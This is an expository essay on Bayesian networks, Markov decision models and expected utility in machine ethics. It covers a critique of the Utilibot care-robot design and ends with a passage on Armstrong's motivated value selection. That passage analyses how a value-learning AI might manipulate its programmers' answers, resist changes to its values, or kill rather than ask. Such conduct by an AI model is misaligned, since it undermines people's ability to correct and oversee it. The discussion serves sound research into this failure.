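# Bayesian Networks and Markov Models in Machine Ethics, and the Maximising of Expected Utility

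## What Bayesian networks, Markov models and expected utility are

Machine ethics studies how to build machines that take moral considerations into account in their decisions. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field and sorts machines using a scale from the philosopher James Moor. Some machines merely have an ethical impact, like the robot camel jockeys that replaced enslaved children in Qatar. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent. It handles money honestly because its programmers made it accurate, but it has no representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles and uses them to work out what to do, much as a chess program represents the board and works out the legal moves. People are full ethical agents, with free will, consciousness and the ability to justify their judgements. Research in machine ethics aims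 mainly at explicit agents.

An explicit agent rarely knows for certain what its actions will cause, so it needs a way to reason about probabilities. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, note that researchers have applied Bayesian networks and Markov models to machine ethics, mostly to maximise expected utility. Before most of the field existed, the statistician I. J. Good (1986) suggested in *Ethical machines* that an ultra-intelligent machine might adopt a Bayesian utilitarianism and choose whatever maximises expected utility. He considered rules such as Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics a starting point, but too coarse for quantitative questions like how to share scarce resources. The obstacles he saw included how to compare utilities between people, how much weight to give future generations, and what moral value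 to give other organisms.

"Bayesian utilitarianism" combines a rule for choosing under uncertainty with a view about what is good. A person can accept either without the other, and those who build the formal models below are committed only to the rule.

### Bayes' rule and Bayesian networks

Take an invented case, with invented numbers throughout. A care robot watches over a sleeping patient and must decide whether to wake him. The patient is in distress with probability 0.1. A bedside alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if he is in distress and with probability 0.2 if he is well. These figures run from the patient's condition to the alarm, whereas the robot hears the alarm and needs to get back to the condition. Bayes' rule does the reversal:

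P(distress | alarm) = P(alarm | distress) × P(distress) / P(alarm)

The top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The bottom adds the probability of a true alarm, 0.09, to that of a false one, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which makes 0.27. So the probability of distress after an alarm is 0.09 / 0.27, or 1/3. In 1,000 such nights, the patient would be in distress on 100, and the alarm would sound on 90 of those. It would also sound on 180 of the 900 nights when he is well. Two alarms in three are false, even though the device is fairly good, because distress is rare. On the 730 silent nights the patient would be in distress 10 times, so silence lowers the probability of distress to 1/73, about 0.014.

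With two variables there is nothing more to do. Real cases have dozens, and a full table of their joint probabilities grows exponentially. A Bayesian network keeps the problem manageable. It is a directed graph, without cycles, in which each node is an uncertain variable and carries a table of its probabilities given its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing into it. The joint probability of everything is then the product of those tables:

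P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

In the example, the graph has one arrow, from distress to alarm, and the product is P(distress) × P(alarm | distress). If the robot has ten yes-or-no sensors instead of one, a full joint table over the eleven variables needs 2,047 independent numbers. A network with an arrow from distress to each sensor needs only 21 (one for the prior and two for each sensor). The network needs fewer numbers because it assumes, as the graph shows, that once the patient's condition is fixed, one sensor's reading carries no information about another's. This assumption is false if all ten sensors share a power supply that sometimes fails. The network then needs a node for the power supply, or the robot will count one fault as ten pieces of evidence.

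### Expected utility and the influence diagram

Probabilities alone do not settle whether to wake the patient. The robot also needs a measure of how bad each mistake would be, and the example supplies one:

| | Patient in distress | Patient well |
|---|---|---|
| Wake him | 0 | −5 |
| Leave him asleep | −100 | 0 |

The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

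EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

An influence diagram (also called a decision network) puts this calculation into the graph. It keeps the chance nodes of a Bayesian network and adds a decision node, whose value the agent sets, and a utility node, which holds a table like the one above. Here the arrows into the utility node come from distress and the decision. Unlike these, the arrow from the alarm to the decision means that the robot will know the alarm's reading when it chooses. No arrow runs from distress to the decision, because the robot never sees the patient's condition directly.

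Solving the diagram means taking each possible reading in turn, updating the probability of distress, and picking the action with the higher expected utility. After an alarm, waking the patient has an expected utility of 2/3 × (−5) = −3.3, and leaving him asleep has 1/3 × (−100) = −33.3, so the robot wakes him although he is probably fine. After silence, leaving him asleep has an expected utility of −1.4 and waking him has −4.9, so the robot lets him sleep. The two expected utilities are equal when the probability of distress is 1/21, a little under 5 per cent, so the robot should wake him whenever the probability is higher than that.

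Without the alarm, the robot would have only the prior of 0.1. That is above the threshold of 1/21, so it would wake the patient every night, with an expected utility of 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. With the alarm, the expected utility over all nights is 0.27 × (−3.33) + 0.73 × (−1.37) = −1.9, so the alarm is worth 2.6 units. However accurate the alarm was, it would be worth nothing if its readings could never change the robot's decision.

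The robot's choice depends heavily on the size of the utilities as well as their order. Suppose that leaving a distressed patient scores −40 instead of −100. The outcomes are still ranked the same way, but the robot without an alarm should now leave the patient asleep, because that has an expected utility of −4 and waking him still scores −4.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Two sets of utilities rank "wet", "dry with an umbrella" and "dry without one" in the same order but lead to opposite choices. This is uncomfortable for a machine with moral responsibilities. Most people could agree that neglecting a man in distress is worse than disturbing a well one, but it is much harder to settle whether it is eight or twenty times worse, and the robot's choice depends on which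 figure is used.

Decision theorists also disagree about how to read P(o | a). Evidential decision theorists read it as an ordinary conditional probability, so an action counts as better if it is good news about the world. Causal decision theorists count only the outcomes that the action would cause. The two readings agree whenever the agent's choice is no evidence about the background facts, and those facts and the choice together fix the chances of each outcome. Both conditions hold for the robot. Once it has taken the alarm into account, its decision to wake the patient is no further evidence that he was in distress.

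### Markov decision processes

The robot so far chooses once. A night of care is a string of choices, and leaving the patient now affects what the robot will face ten minutes later. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the two models that deal with this. The simpler is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four parts:

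- S, a set of states of the world;
- A, a set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- R(s, a), the reward that the agent can expect at once from taking action *a* in state *s*.

An agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in, though the effects of its actions may be uncertain. Under the Markov property, the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The modeller must therefore include any morally relevant part of the past in the present state. For example, if the patient asked the robot not to wake him and the robot agreed, that promise can affect the reward only if the state includes it.

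A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret the sum as the total reward an agent could expect if the process had a 1 − γ chance of stopping at every step. Discounting is still a substantive choice when the rewards stand for harms. With γ at 0.9, a harm of 100 units twenty steps ahead counts for about 12. Good's question about how much weight to give the future becomes the choice of a single parameter, which an engineer may well make for computational convenience.

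The value V(s) of a state is the discounted sum that the agent can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ × Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the highest total, across the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted average value of the next state. Value iteration solves the equation by starting with a value of zero for every state, computing the right-hand side, and repeating with the results as the new values until they barely change.

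The invented night illustrates the difference between reward and value if it runs in ten-minute steps with γ = 0.9 and the table of utilities gives the reward for each step. A well patient whom the robot leaves asleep becomes distressed with probability 0.02 before the next step, and a distressed one stays distressed. Waking a patient summons a nurse and ends the process. One policy is never to wake anyone. For a distressed patient, its value solves V = −100 + 0.9V, which gives −1,000. For a well patient, it solves V = 0.9 × (0.98V + 0.02 × (−1,000)), which gives about −153. The immediate reward for leaving a well patient asleep is zero, so this negative value comes entirely from the distress he may suffer later under this policy.

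If the robot could see the patient's condition, the best policy would be to wake him when he is in distress and otherwise let him sleep. This policy has a value of zero in both states, so the robot would lose nothing. All the losses in the original example occur because the robot has to guess the patient's condition.

### Hidden states and the worth of information

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see. It has two extra parts: a set of observations, and a function O(s′, a, o) that gives the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to state *s′*. In place of the state the agent works with a belief state *b*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After each action and observation it revises that distribution:

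b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) × b(s) ] / P(o | a, b)

This is Bayes' rule with one extra step, the sum in brackets, which adjusts the old probabilities for whatever may have changed since the last observation. The new observation then revises them, and the denominator makes the results add up to one. After the alarm stayed silent, the robot's probability of distress was 0.014. Ten minutes later, before any new reading, it has risen to 0.033 because the patient's condition may have worsened. If the alarm is silent again, the probability falls to 0.004, but if it sounds, the probability rises to 0.13.

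Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the same update with a robot on a row of four squares. The third square is the goal and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the wrong way. The robot is equally likely to start on any of the three plain squares. After it tries to move east and does not see the goal, its belief shifts to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth squares. After a second such attempt, the figures are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot is now probably on the last square, but it never becomes quite certain, because any of its moves might have failed.

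The belief state contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to its current state, so an agent that has computed it correctly can forget the rest. This lets one treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for an action under a given belief is then the average of R(s, a), weighted by b(s). Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks odd, since the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that things are going well. They reply that beliefs computed from a correct model match the true frequencies, so the expected reward is real. The reply is sound, but only if the model is correct. If the care robot's model understates how often patients fall into distress, the expected reward will overstate how well its policy serves them.

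The way expected utility varies with belief explains why information is worth having. In the one-shot version of the example, with *b* for the probability of distress, waking has an expected utility of −5(1 − b) and leaving has −100b. Each is a straight line in *b*, and the robot gets the higher of the two. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, so here the value is lowest at an intermediate belief and rises towards the ends, where the agent is sure of the facts. The lowest point is at 1/21, with a value of about −4.8. The alarm moves the robot from a prior of 0.1, close to that point, to either 1/3 or 1/73, where the values are higher. Their average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is the −1.9 found earlier. Because the curve is convex, a free observation can never lower expected utility. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the best value over any finite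 number of steps has this shape in every POMDP, though it can be hard to compute because the number of lines can grow very fast.

A POMDP therefore needs no special category for actions that gather information. A robot may learn that it has reached a dead end by moving forward, and stopping to ask the way takes time, so every action both changes the world and informs the agent, and the optimal policy takes both effects into account. Suppose the care robot may wait for a second, independent reading before it decides, and that the patient's condition stays the same meanwhile. After an alarm, waiting is pointless because the robot would wake the patient even if the second reading were silent, since the probability of distress would be 1/17, still above the threshold of 1/21. After a first silence, a second reading could change the decision, because an alarm would raise the probability to that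 same 1/17. The option to wait then adds about 0.25 units of expected utility, and is worth taking as long as the delay would reduce a distressed patient's utility by fewer than 18 units. The policy on when to wait follows from the probabilities and utilities, without a separate rule telling the robot to double-check or to act quickly.

The methods of Kaelbling and colleagues require listing every state, which is impractical for a ward with many patients and symptoms. A dynamic Bayesian network describes the same process more compactly by representing the state as a set of variables, each with a small probability table. It repeats a Bayesian network at each time step, with arrows from one step to the next.

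### The axioms behind expected utility

One argument for maximising expected utility is that it gives the best results in the long run. If the care robot faces the same choice on thousands of independent nights, then by the law of large numbers its average result per night will almost certainly be close to the expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the weaknesses of this argument. Many decisions occur only once or a few times, and repeated ones are often not independent: if one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail too. Using the argument here also raises a moral worry, because the robot's good record with other people does not compensate a patient it neglects one night.

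The more influential defence starts from preferences. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the history from Pascal, who valued a gamble at its average payout in money, to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 replaced money with the satisfaction it brings, on the ground that each further coin matters less to a rich man. That still left open where a person's utilities were to come from. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in 1944 with a theorem about preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with probabilities attached. It has four axioms:

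- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance of B is at least as good as the same chance of A, provided that whatever happens otherwise is the same in both cases.

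An agent whose preferences meet all four behaves as if it gave each outcome a number and maximised the average. If its preferences break any of them, no such numbers exist. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales. If a peaceful night has a utility of 0 and neglecting a distressed patient has −100, then the robot's utility of −5 for waking a well man means that whoever chose the numbers is indifferent between waking him for certain and a lottery with a 5 per cent chance of neglect and a 95 per cent chance of a peaceful night.

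People have disputed each of the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so bad that no chance of it is small enough to accept, yet many people say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars. The usual answer is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and so accept a tiny chance of death for a small gain. Continuity matters for machine ethics because an absolute prohibition, which no benefit may outweigh at any probability, violates it.

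The best-known problem for the independence axiom comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 of those 34. Neither pays anything on the remaining tickets. Many people take the option with the $2,500 prize. The two choices differ only on 66 tickets, and within each choice both options pay the same on those tickets. Under independence, the agent should ignore them, which makes the two choices identical. No assignment of utilities fits both popular answers. Whether this counts against the people or the axiom is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of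 Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the theory, along with infinite values, goods that can't be compared, and probabilities too vague to express as a single number.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette table, but a robot in a sickroom has only its own estimates. Leonard Savage covered that case in 1954 with a longer list of axioms, from which both the agent's probabilities and its utilities follow. The probabilities in a Bayesian network are usually degrees of belief, as in Savage's theory, held by a modeller or a machine.

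### Why maximising expected utility is not yet utilitarianism

The word "utility" has changed its meaning, which causes much confusion. For Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick it meant pleasure or happiness. In modern decision theory it is normally a measure of preference, whatever the preference is for, and the axioms require neither selfishness nor benevolence.

Utilitarianism specifies what the utility function should measure. As Zhong and colleagues formulate it, the best action is the one that leads to the greatest net well-being for all. Written as a utility function, that is U = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, where each *w* is the well-being of one person affected. Suppose the care robot has two patients and can bring about either of two results. One leaves them with well-being of 10 and 0, the other with 4 and 4. A utilitarian robot chooses the first, because its total is 10 rather than 8. A robot whose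 utility is the well-being of the worse-off patient chooses the second. A robot whose utility is the negative of the hospital's legal costs chooses whichever result is less likely to end in court. All three maximise expected utility and can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Conversely, someone who cares only about total well-being might still decline to maximise its expectation because they are averse to risk.

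The utilitarian sum also needs a common scale for different patients' well-being, which the theorem does not provide. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities come from one agent's preferences, with an arbitrary zero and unit, so they give no meaning to the claim that waking is worse for Alice than for Bob. The two might rank every lottery identically while one finds the options wonderful or unbearable and the other finds them all mildly disappointing. A designer has to get the common scale from somewhere else, which is the problem of comparing utilities between people that Good had raised.

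The economist John Harsanyi proved theorems that, he claimed, justify utilitarianism from assumptions about rational preference. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had perhaps shown overall good to be a sum of individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but had not connected those utilities with well-being. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi, arguing that "well-being" has no precise quantitative meaning of its own. If that is right, the objection is much weaker. Even so, Harsanyi's argument concerns how to combine several people's utilities into a judgement of overall good, and a designer can make a single machine satisfy the axioms of expected utility without combining people's utilities. The Utilibot, a household robot proposed in 2005, does combine them, and bases its utilities on human well-being.

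## A household robot designed to maximise well-being

In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) designed a robot that would mop floors, make tea and watch over its owner's health. It would choose actions by their expected effect on the owner's well-being. According to the figures he cites, about 12 million non-fatal accidental injuries occurred in American homes each year, and the most common fatal accidents were falls, poisonings, and fires or burns. A service robot could cause any of these with a wet floor, a cleaning spray or a stove left on.

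Earlier designers had handled such dangers with fixed precautions. The Care-O-bot, a robot for elderly and disabled people, had duplicate critical sensors and limits on its movement during certain actions. Cloos thought such precautions would stop being enough, because a robot that learns new tasks will do things its designers never foresaw. He wanted the robot to work out the safest action itself, whatever it was doing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had said that robots could not obey Asimov's laws, because nobody knew how to build one perceptive enough to apply ideas like "injury" and "harm". Cloos's answer was to use quantities the robot could measure, such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and temperature.

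### Utilitarianism as criterion, decision theory as procedure

Cloos's robot follows act utilitarianism, which holds that an action is right if and only if no alternative would produce more total utility. He considers two objections to implementing this theory in a machine. The omniscience objection, which he found in a 2004 paper by Anderson, Anderson and Armen, is that the theory demands the action that will turn out best, which nobody can know in advance. The intractability objection, from Allen, Varner and Zinser, is that no computer could calculate all the consequences of all possible actions for everyone for all time.

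Cloos replies that both objections confuse a criterion of right action with a decision procedure. Most utilitarians, he argues, use the principle of utility to define what makes an action right, but do not require anyone to show that an action meets this standard before choosing it. A robot can therefore have utilitarianism as its criterion and use a different method to decide. Cloos chooses maximising expected utility as that method.

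This avoids the need for omniscience, since the procedure requires only probabilities. However, a robot following the procedure will sometimes choose an action that is wrong by the criterion. The care robot of the previous section wakes its patient after every alarm, although two alarms in three are false. On nights with false alarms, letting him sleep would have had a better result, so the robot acted wrongly by the criterion, even though it made the best choice given its information. Utilitarians often accept this by distinguishing wrong actions from blameworthy ones. One bad result therefore does not prove that the robot is faulty.

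The reply to the intractability objection is weaker. Separating the procedure from the criterion helps only if the procedure is easier to carry out, and maximising expected utility still means weighing every outcome in the model. Cloos makes the problem manageable by keeping the model small. Utilibot 1.0 looks after one person in a laboratory flat full of sensors. It does three chores (mopping, making tea and cleaning the worktop) and recognises heart attacks, strokes and irregular heart rhythms. The criterion does not justify leaving anything out of the model, so the designer has to check that each omission is harmless.

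### Inside the Wellnet

The ethical part of the robot is the "Wellnet", a chain of four modules. The first is the User Network, a dynamic Bayesian network of the owner's health. The owner fills in a long medical questionnaire and wears a wireless monitor, developed by NASA, which transmits blood pressure, temperature, breathing, oxygen saturation and an electrocardiogram (ECG). The nodes represent emergencies, risk factors, symptoms and vital signs. Their probabilities come from medical experts, case studies and published statistics, and the robot adjusts them to the owner. For instance, chronic high blood pressure quadruples the risk of a stroke in the figures Cloos uses. The robot can also ask about crushing chest pain, or detect that the owner is pale and sweating.

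The robot updates this network by particle filtering. It keeps a large set of guesses, called particles, each a complete description of the condition the owner might be in. When new readings arrive, it moves every particle one step forward at random, following the network's transition probabilities. Then it weights each particle by how probable the readings would be if it were true, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights.

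Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 particles describe a stroke, and that the robot then receives an abnormal ECG, which has a probability of 0.6 if there is a stroke and 0.05 if there isn't. The stroke particles have a total weight of 20 × 0.6 = 12, and the others have a total weight of 980 × 0.05 = 49. About 197 of the next 1,000 particles will therefore describe a stroke, and the robot's estimate of the probability of a stroke rises from 2 to about 20 per cent. This procedure applies Bayes' rule by sampling, and its result gets closer to the exact answer as the number of particles grows.

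The Environment Network treats the house in the same way. It holds the probability of a fall given a wet floor, or of poisoning given carbon monoxide, and maps the dangers so the robot can estimate how likely a fall is in the kitchen, for example. A bar code or radio tag scanner identifies household products, and a toxicology database supplies their effects on people.

The Decision Network joins the two and adds decisions and utilities, which makes it an influence diagram repeated over time. A separate Task Network supplies the available actions, each with its preconditions and effects. For example, heating water for tea requires water and a hot stove, and produces hot water. The robot may also act to get information. Before mopping, it can ask whether the owner will be going into the kitchen in the next twenty minutes.

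### Utilities from vital signs

Cloos sets the utilities by hand on a scale from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for optimal vital signs. A body temperature of 108°F or more gets −1,000 because it is fatal, and he suggests that a high fever of 104°F might get −800. There are too many combinations of symptoms to score one by one, so he groups them by attribute and adds up harms, such as those from a repeated stroke.

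He claims that this scale avoids arbitrariness because the best values of the vital signs are facts about the human species, such as a blood pressure of 120/80. Biology does fix which readings are good and which are fatal, but it does not fix the numbers in between, and the robot's choices depend on those. On the von Neumann–Morgenstern reading of utility, a fever at −800 is exactly as bad as a gamble with probability *p* of death and otherwise perfect health, where

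−800 = p × (−1,000) + (1 − p) × 1,000

This gives p = 0.9. A robot with these utilities would treat the fever with a drug that had an 85% chance of killing the patient and a 15% chance of restoring perfect health, since the drug has an expected utility of −700.

Cloos offers −800 only as an illustration. He also suggests scoring a reading by its distance from the optimum or from the extremes, but this does not remove the difficulty. A straight line from +1,000 at a normal 98.6°F to −1,000 at 108°F puts the same fever at about −150, and the robot would then accept a 57 per cent risk of death to be rid of it. For the robot to accept no more than a 1 per cent risk, the fever must score at least 980. Most illnesses that people recover from would therefore have to score within a narrow band near the top of the scale, and hardly anyone would place them there from a thermometer reading. Harms can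 also add up to a score worse than death, as when two conditions at −800 each total −1,600, and Cloos gives no rule to prevent this.

### From single choices to a plan

The Decision Network can find the best single action, but many household dangers depend on a sequence of events. Chemicals sprayed on a worktop with fruit on it do no harm until someone eats the fruit. Whether mopping is safe depends on who crosses the floor while it dries. Cloos therefore adds the Wellnet Planner, which turns the Decision Network into a Markov decision process and solves it by policy iteration.

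Policy iteration starts with any policy and works out the value of every state under it. In each state it switches to whichever action scores best given those values, and it repeats the two steps until nothing changes. In the previous section's invented night, the policy of never waking the patient gave the distressed state a value of −1,000 and the well state −153. Waking him would score 0 when he is distressed and −5 when he is well, so the improved policy wakes him in both states. Under that policy the well state has a value of −5, but letting him sleep for one more step and then following the policy would score −4.4. The next policy therefore lets a well patient sleep and wakes a distressed one. Its value is zero in both states, and the method stops because no switch improves it.

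The planner needs rewards, and Cloos sets these by hand too. In an emergency the robot gets a large positive reward for finding the telephone or the patient and a negative one in all other states, so that it does not take a slow, cautious route. It also gets a negative reward for spraying cleaner near food. It is unclear how these rewards fit with the scale of vital signs. In an MDP the long-run value of each state follows from the rewards through the Bellman equation, so a designer cannot set rewards and values independently. If the model includes the chance that the owner eats the contaminated fruit and falls ill, the penalty for spraying counts the same harm twice. If the model leaves that chance out, the penalty is a rule against spraying near food, much like the fixed precautions Cloos wanted to replace. He says the robot must learn in training to link the penalty with the later harm,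 but he does not explain how.

The User Network's output also does not match what the planner needs. The network produces probabilities, such as a 20 per cent chance of a stroke, while the planner is an MDP, which assumes that the agent knows the current state. Cloos relies on the laboratory's sensors to make every relevant state observable. This is plausible for a wet floor or a lit stove, but a stroke is harder to observe because the robot has to infer it from its effects.

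### The later versions, and whether anyone built one

The planned Utilibot 2.0 would account for this uncertainty by replacing the MDP with a POMDP, which also allows for faulty sensors. It would also widen the measure of well-being, which in the first version covers only physical functioning, to include pleasure and pain as the owner feels them. To measure these, it would use a health questionnaire and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on experienced utility. The robot would suggest exercise, read e-books aloud and listen to the owner's troubles. Cloos does not say how many units of pleasure would make up for a rise in blood pressure, a figure the robot would need when advising an owner who enjoys rich food.

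Utilibot 3.0 was meant to aim at something close to happiness and, because happiness depends so much on other people, to take a second person into account. It is the first version with anything to add up across people, as utilitarianism requires. Cloos proposes using game theory for this. Game theory can help a robot predict how two people will respond to each other and to the robot, but it does not provide a common scale for comparing their happiness.

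Nobody seems to have built any of the three. AAAI (2005), a scientific society for artificial intelligence, included the paper in the volume of its autumn symposium on machine ethics. Cloos calls it a sketch of a potential implementation and reports no experiments or complete probability table. Others have since developed parts of the idea independently. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* describes a robot that uses an internal simulation to estimate the consequences of its actions. *Toward Informed AV Decision-Making* (Zahedi, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2025) presents a dynamic Bayesian network that infers the well-being of a self-driving car's user and the mental states of other road users, then passes these estimates to the car's decision-making.

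### Aspirin for a suspected stroke

Even without experiments, one can test the design on its main example, a medical emergency. When the Utilibot detects one, it calls an ambulance, transmits the patient's vital signs, gives oxygen through a mask and hands over a chewable aspirin. Cloos calls these "non-threatening actions" and writes that taking 160 to 325 mg of aspirin during a stroke greatly reduces the likelihood of death.

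Current medical advice is the opposite. The American Stroke Association's *Aspirin and Stroke* advises against taking aspirin during a stroke, because some strokes come from a burst blood vessel instead of a clot, and aspirin could make the bleeding worse. Encompass Health's *Is aspirin therapy beneficial for stroke prevention* explains that it takes a test such as a CT scan to tell which kind it is, so a helper at home cannot tell.

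The CDC's *Stroke Facts* puts the share of American strokes caused by a blocked vessel at about 87 per cent, which leaves 13 per cent for bleeds. The following utilities are invented, but they use Cloos's scale:

| | Clot (87%) | Bleed (13%) |
|---|---|---|
| Give aspirin at once | −380 | −900 |
| Give no aspirin | −400 | −600 |

Aspirin here brings a gain of 20 units if the stroke is a clot and a loss of 300 if it is a bleed. Cloos's account of the User Network has a node for stroke but mentions none for its type. If whoever fills in the utilities has the usual kind of stroke in mind, aspirin scores −380 against −400, and the robot gives it. With the type included, the calculation is:

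EU(aspirin) = 0.87 × (−380) + 0.13 × (−900) = −447.6

EU(no aspirin) = 0.87 × (−400) + 0.13 × (−600) = −426

The robot now withholds the aspirin. The two options have equal expected utility when the probability of a bleed is 20/320, or about 6 per cent, so under these utilities even a fairly small chance of a bleed reverses the decision.

The answer depends on the utilities chosen. With the CDC's figure of 13 per cent for the share of strokes that are bleeds, giving aspirin has the higher expected utility whenever the harm in a bleed is less than about 6.7 times the benefit in a clot. That share is uncertain. *Burden of stroke in the United States of America, 1990–2021* estimates 412,025 strokes for 2021, of which 311,587 were clots, so about 24 per cent were bleeds. With that figure, the harm has to be less than about 3.1 times the benefit. If the harm were five times the benefit, the robot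 would give aspirin on the CDC's figure and withhold it on the other. The calculation therefore cannot show that the medical advice is correct, since that depends on the real sizes of the benefit and the harm.

The robot could have chosen correctly between these two options without a node for the type of stroke. A designer who knew about bleeds could have entered the average utilities for strokes in general, −447.6 with aspirin and −426 without, and the robot would have withheld the aspirin. The averages are no longer enough once the robot or someone else can learn more. If the patient could have aspirin after a hospital scan showed a clot, and the delay halved the benefit from 20 units to 10, waiting would have an expected utility of 0.87 × (−390) + 0.13 × (−600) = −417.3, which is better than either option in the table. A network without the type of stroke cannot represent this plan, because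 it has no variable for the scan to reveal. The robot would also need the POMDP planner that Cloos postponed to version 2.0, because none of the sensors he lists can detect the type.

The robot could also mistake a heart attack for a stroke. Cloos notes that the ECG during a stroke can resemble that of a heart attack, for which aspirin may well be right. Under the American Heart Association's 2024 first-aid guidelines, a helper may encourage an alert adult with chest pain to chew 162 to 325 mg while waiting for the ambulance, unless the person is allergic or has had medical advice against it. If aspirin is worth 100 units in a heart attack (again an invented figure) and the other numbers stay as in the table, a robot that must choose between giving aspirin at once and giving none should give it when the probability of a heart attack is above about 18 per cent. But the Utilibot calls the ambulance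 service in any case, so it has the better option of leaving the aspirin to the operator. The American Heart Association's *Aspirin and Heart Disease* advises people to call 911 before doing anything else, because the operator can check for allergies and other risks and may then recommend an aspirin.

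## An agent that does not know which ethical utility function is right

Cloos wrote the Utilibot's utilities by hand, and fairly small changes to them could reverse the robot's choices. A designer who does not trust any single set of numbers could instead give the machine several candidate utility functions, with a probability for each, and let it learn from people which one is right. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) found that such an agent can have a reason to avoid learning if it maximises expected utility.

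The difficulty is that the agent already has values while it is learning new ones, and it chooses its actions by the values it has. If it learns by asking questions, it could pick whom to ask, wait until people are tired, or phrase the question to get a convenient answer. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. The agent he studies picks the action *a* that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u P(C(u) | w) × u(w) ]

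Here *e* is the evidence so far, and *w* is a possible world, meaning a whole course of events, including what the agent does and hears. Each *u* is a candidate utility function, and C(u) is the claim that *u* is the correct one. The inner sum is the average of the utilities the candidates assign to a world, each weighted by the probability, in that world, that the candidate is correct. The outer sum is ordinary expected utility. "Correct" means only whatever the designers' learning procedure counts as correct, so the formula does not assume that moral truths exist or that they don't.

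### Cake or Death

Armstrong's test case comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent is unsure whether it is right to bake people cakes or to kill them, and gives each view a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or kill three people. If baking is right, the cake is worth 1 and the deaths are worth 0. If killing is right, the three deaths are worth 3 and the cake is worth 0. The agent can also ask its programmer first, without losing utility, and learn which view is right.

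Without asking, baking has an expected utility of 0.5 and killing has 1.5. If the agent asks, it will bake one cake after hearing "cake" and kill three people after hearing "death". The worth of that plan depends on which utility function scores the results:

| | Scored by the present mixture | Scored by the function the answer identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 1.5 | 1.5 |
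| Ask, then act | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The present mixture values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5. Asking has an expected value of 1.0, the average of the two, so the agent kills without asking. If the answer also determines which function counts, the cake is worth 1 and the deaths are worth 3. Asking then has an expected value of 2.0, which is more than the 1.5 from killing without asking, so the agent asks.

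Armstrong's formula gives 2.0, as he worked out in an earlier blog post, *Cake, or death!*. Replacing P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a) looks harmless, but it produces the figure of 1.0. Before it asks, the agent does not know what the programmer will say, so the new term is 0.5 for both functions even in a world where the programmer has said "cake". The agent then judges its future choices by values it will no longer hold. By that standard, almost any change of values seems to lead to worse decisions later, so the agent will tend to resist all of them. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem and warns that designers can easily make this mistake without noticing.

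### An answer the agent can predict

The correct formula still has a subtler fault. Suppose the agent has inferred from observing its programmer that the answer would be "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake, worth 1. If it does not ask, its probabilities stay at 0.5 each and killing three people still scores 1.5, so it kills them. The agent predicts the answer but does not treat the prediction as evidence about what is right. The formula allows this because the probability that cake is right can be 1 if the agent asks and 0.5 if it does not, whatever the programmer would have said.

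The same fault can make an agent too eager to ask. If it could bake three cakes or kill one person, and foresaw that the answer would be "cake", hearing that answer would raise its expected utility from 1.5 to 3. It would therefore sacrifice any amount less than 1.5 units to hear what it already knew. Armstrong points out that this sacrifice might include serious harm to people.

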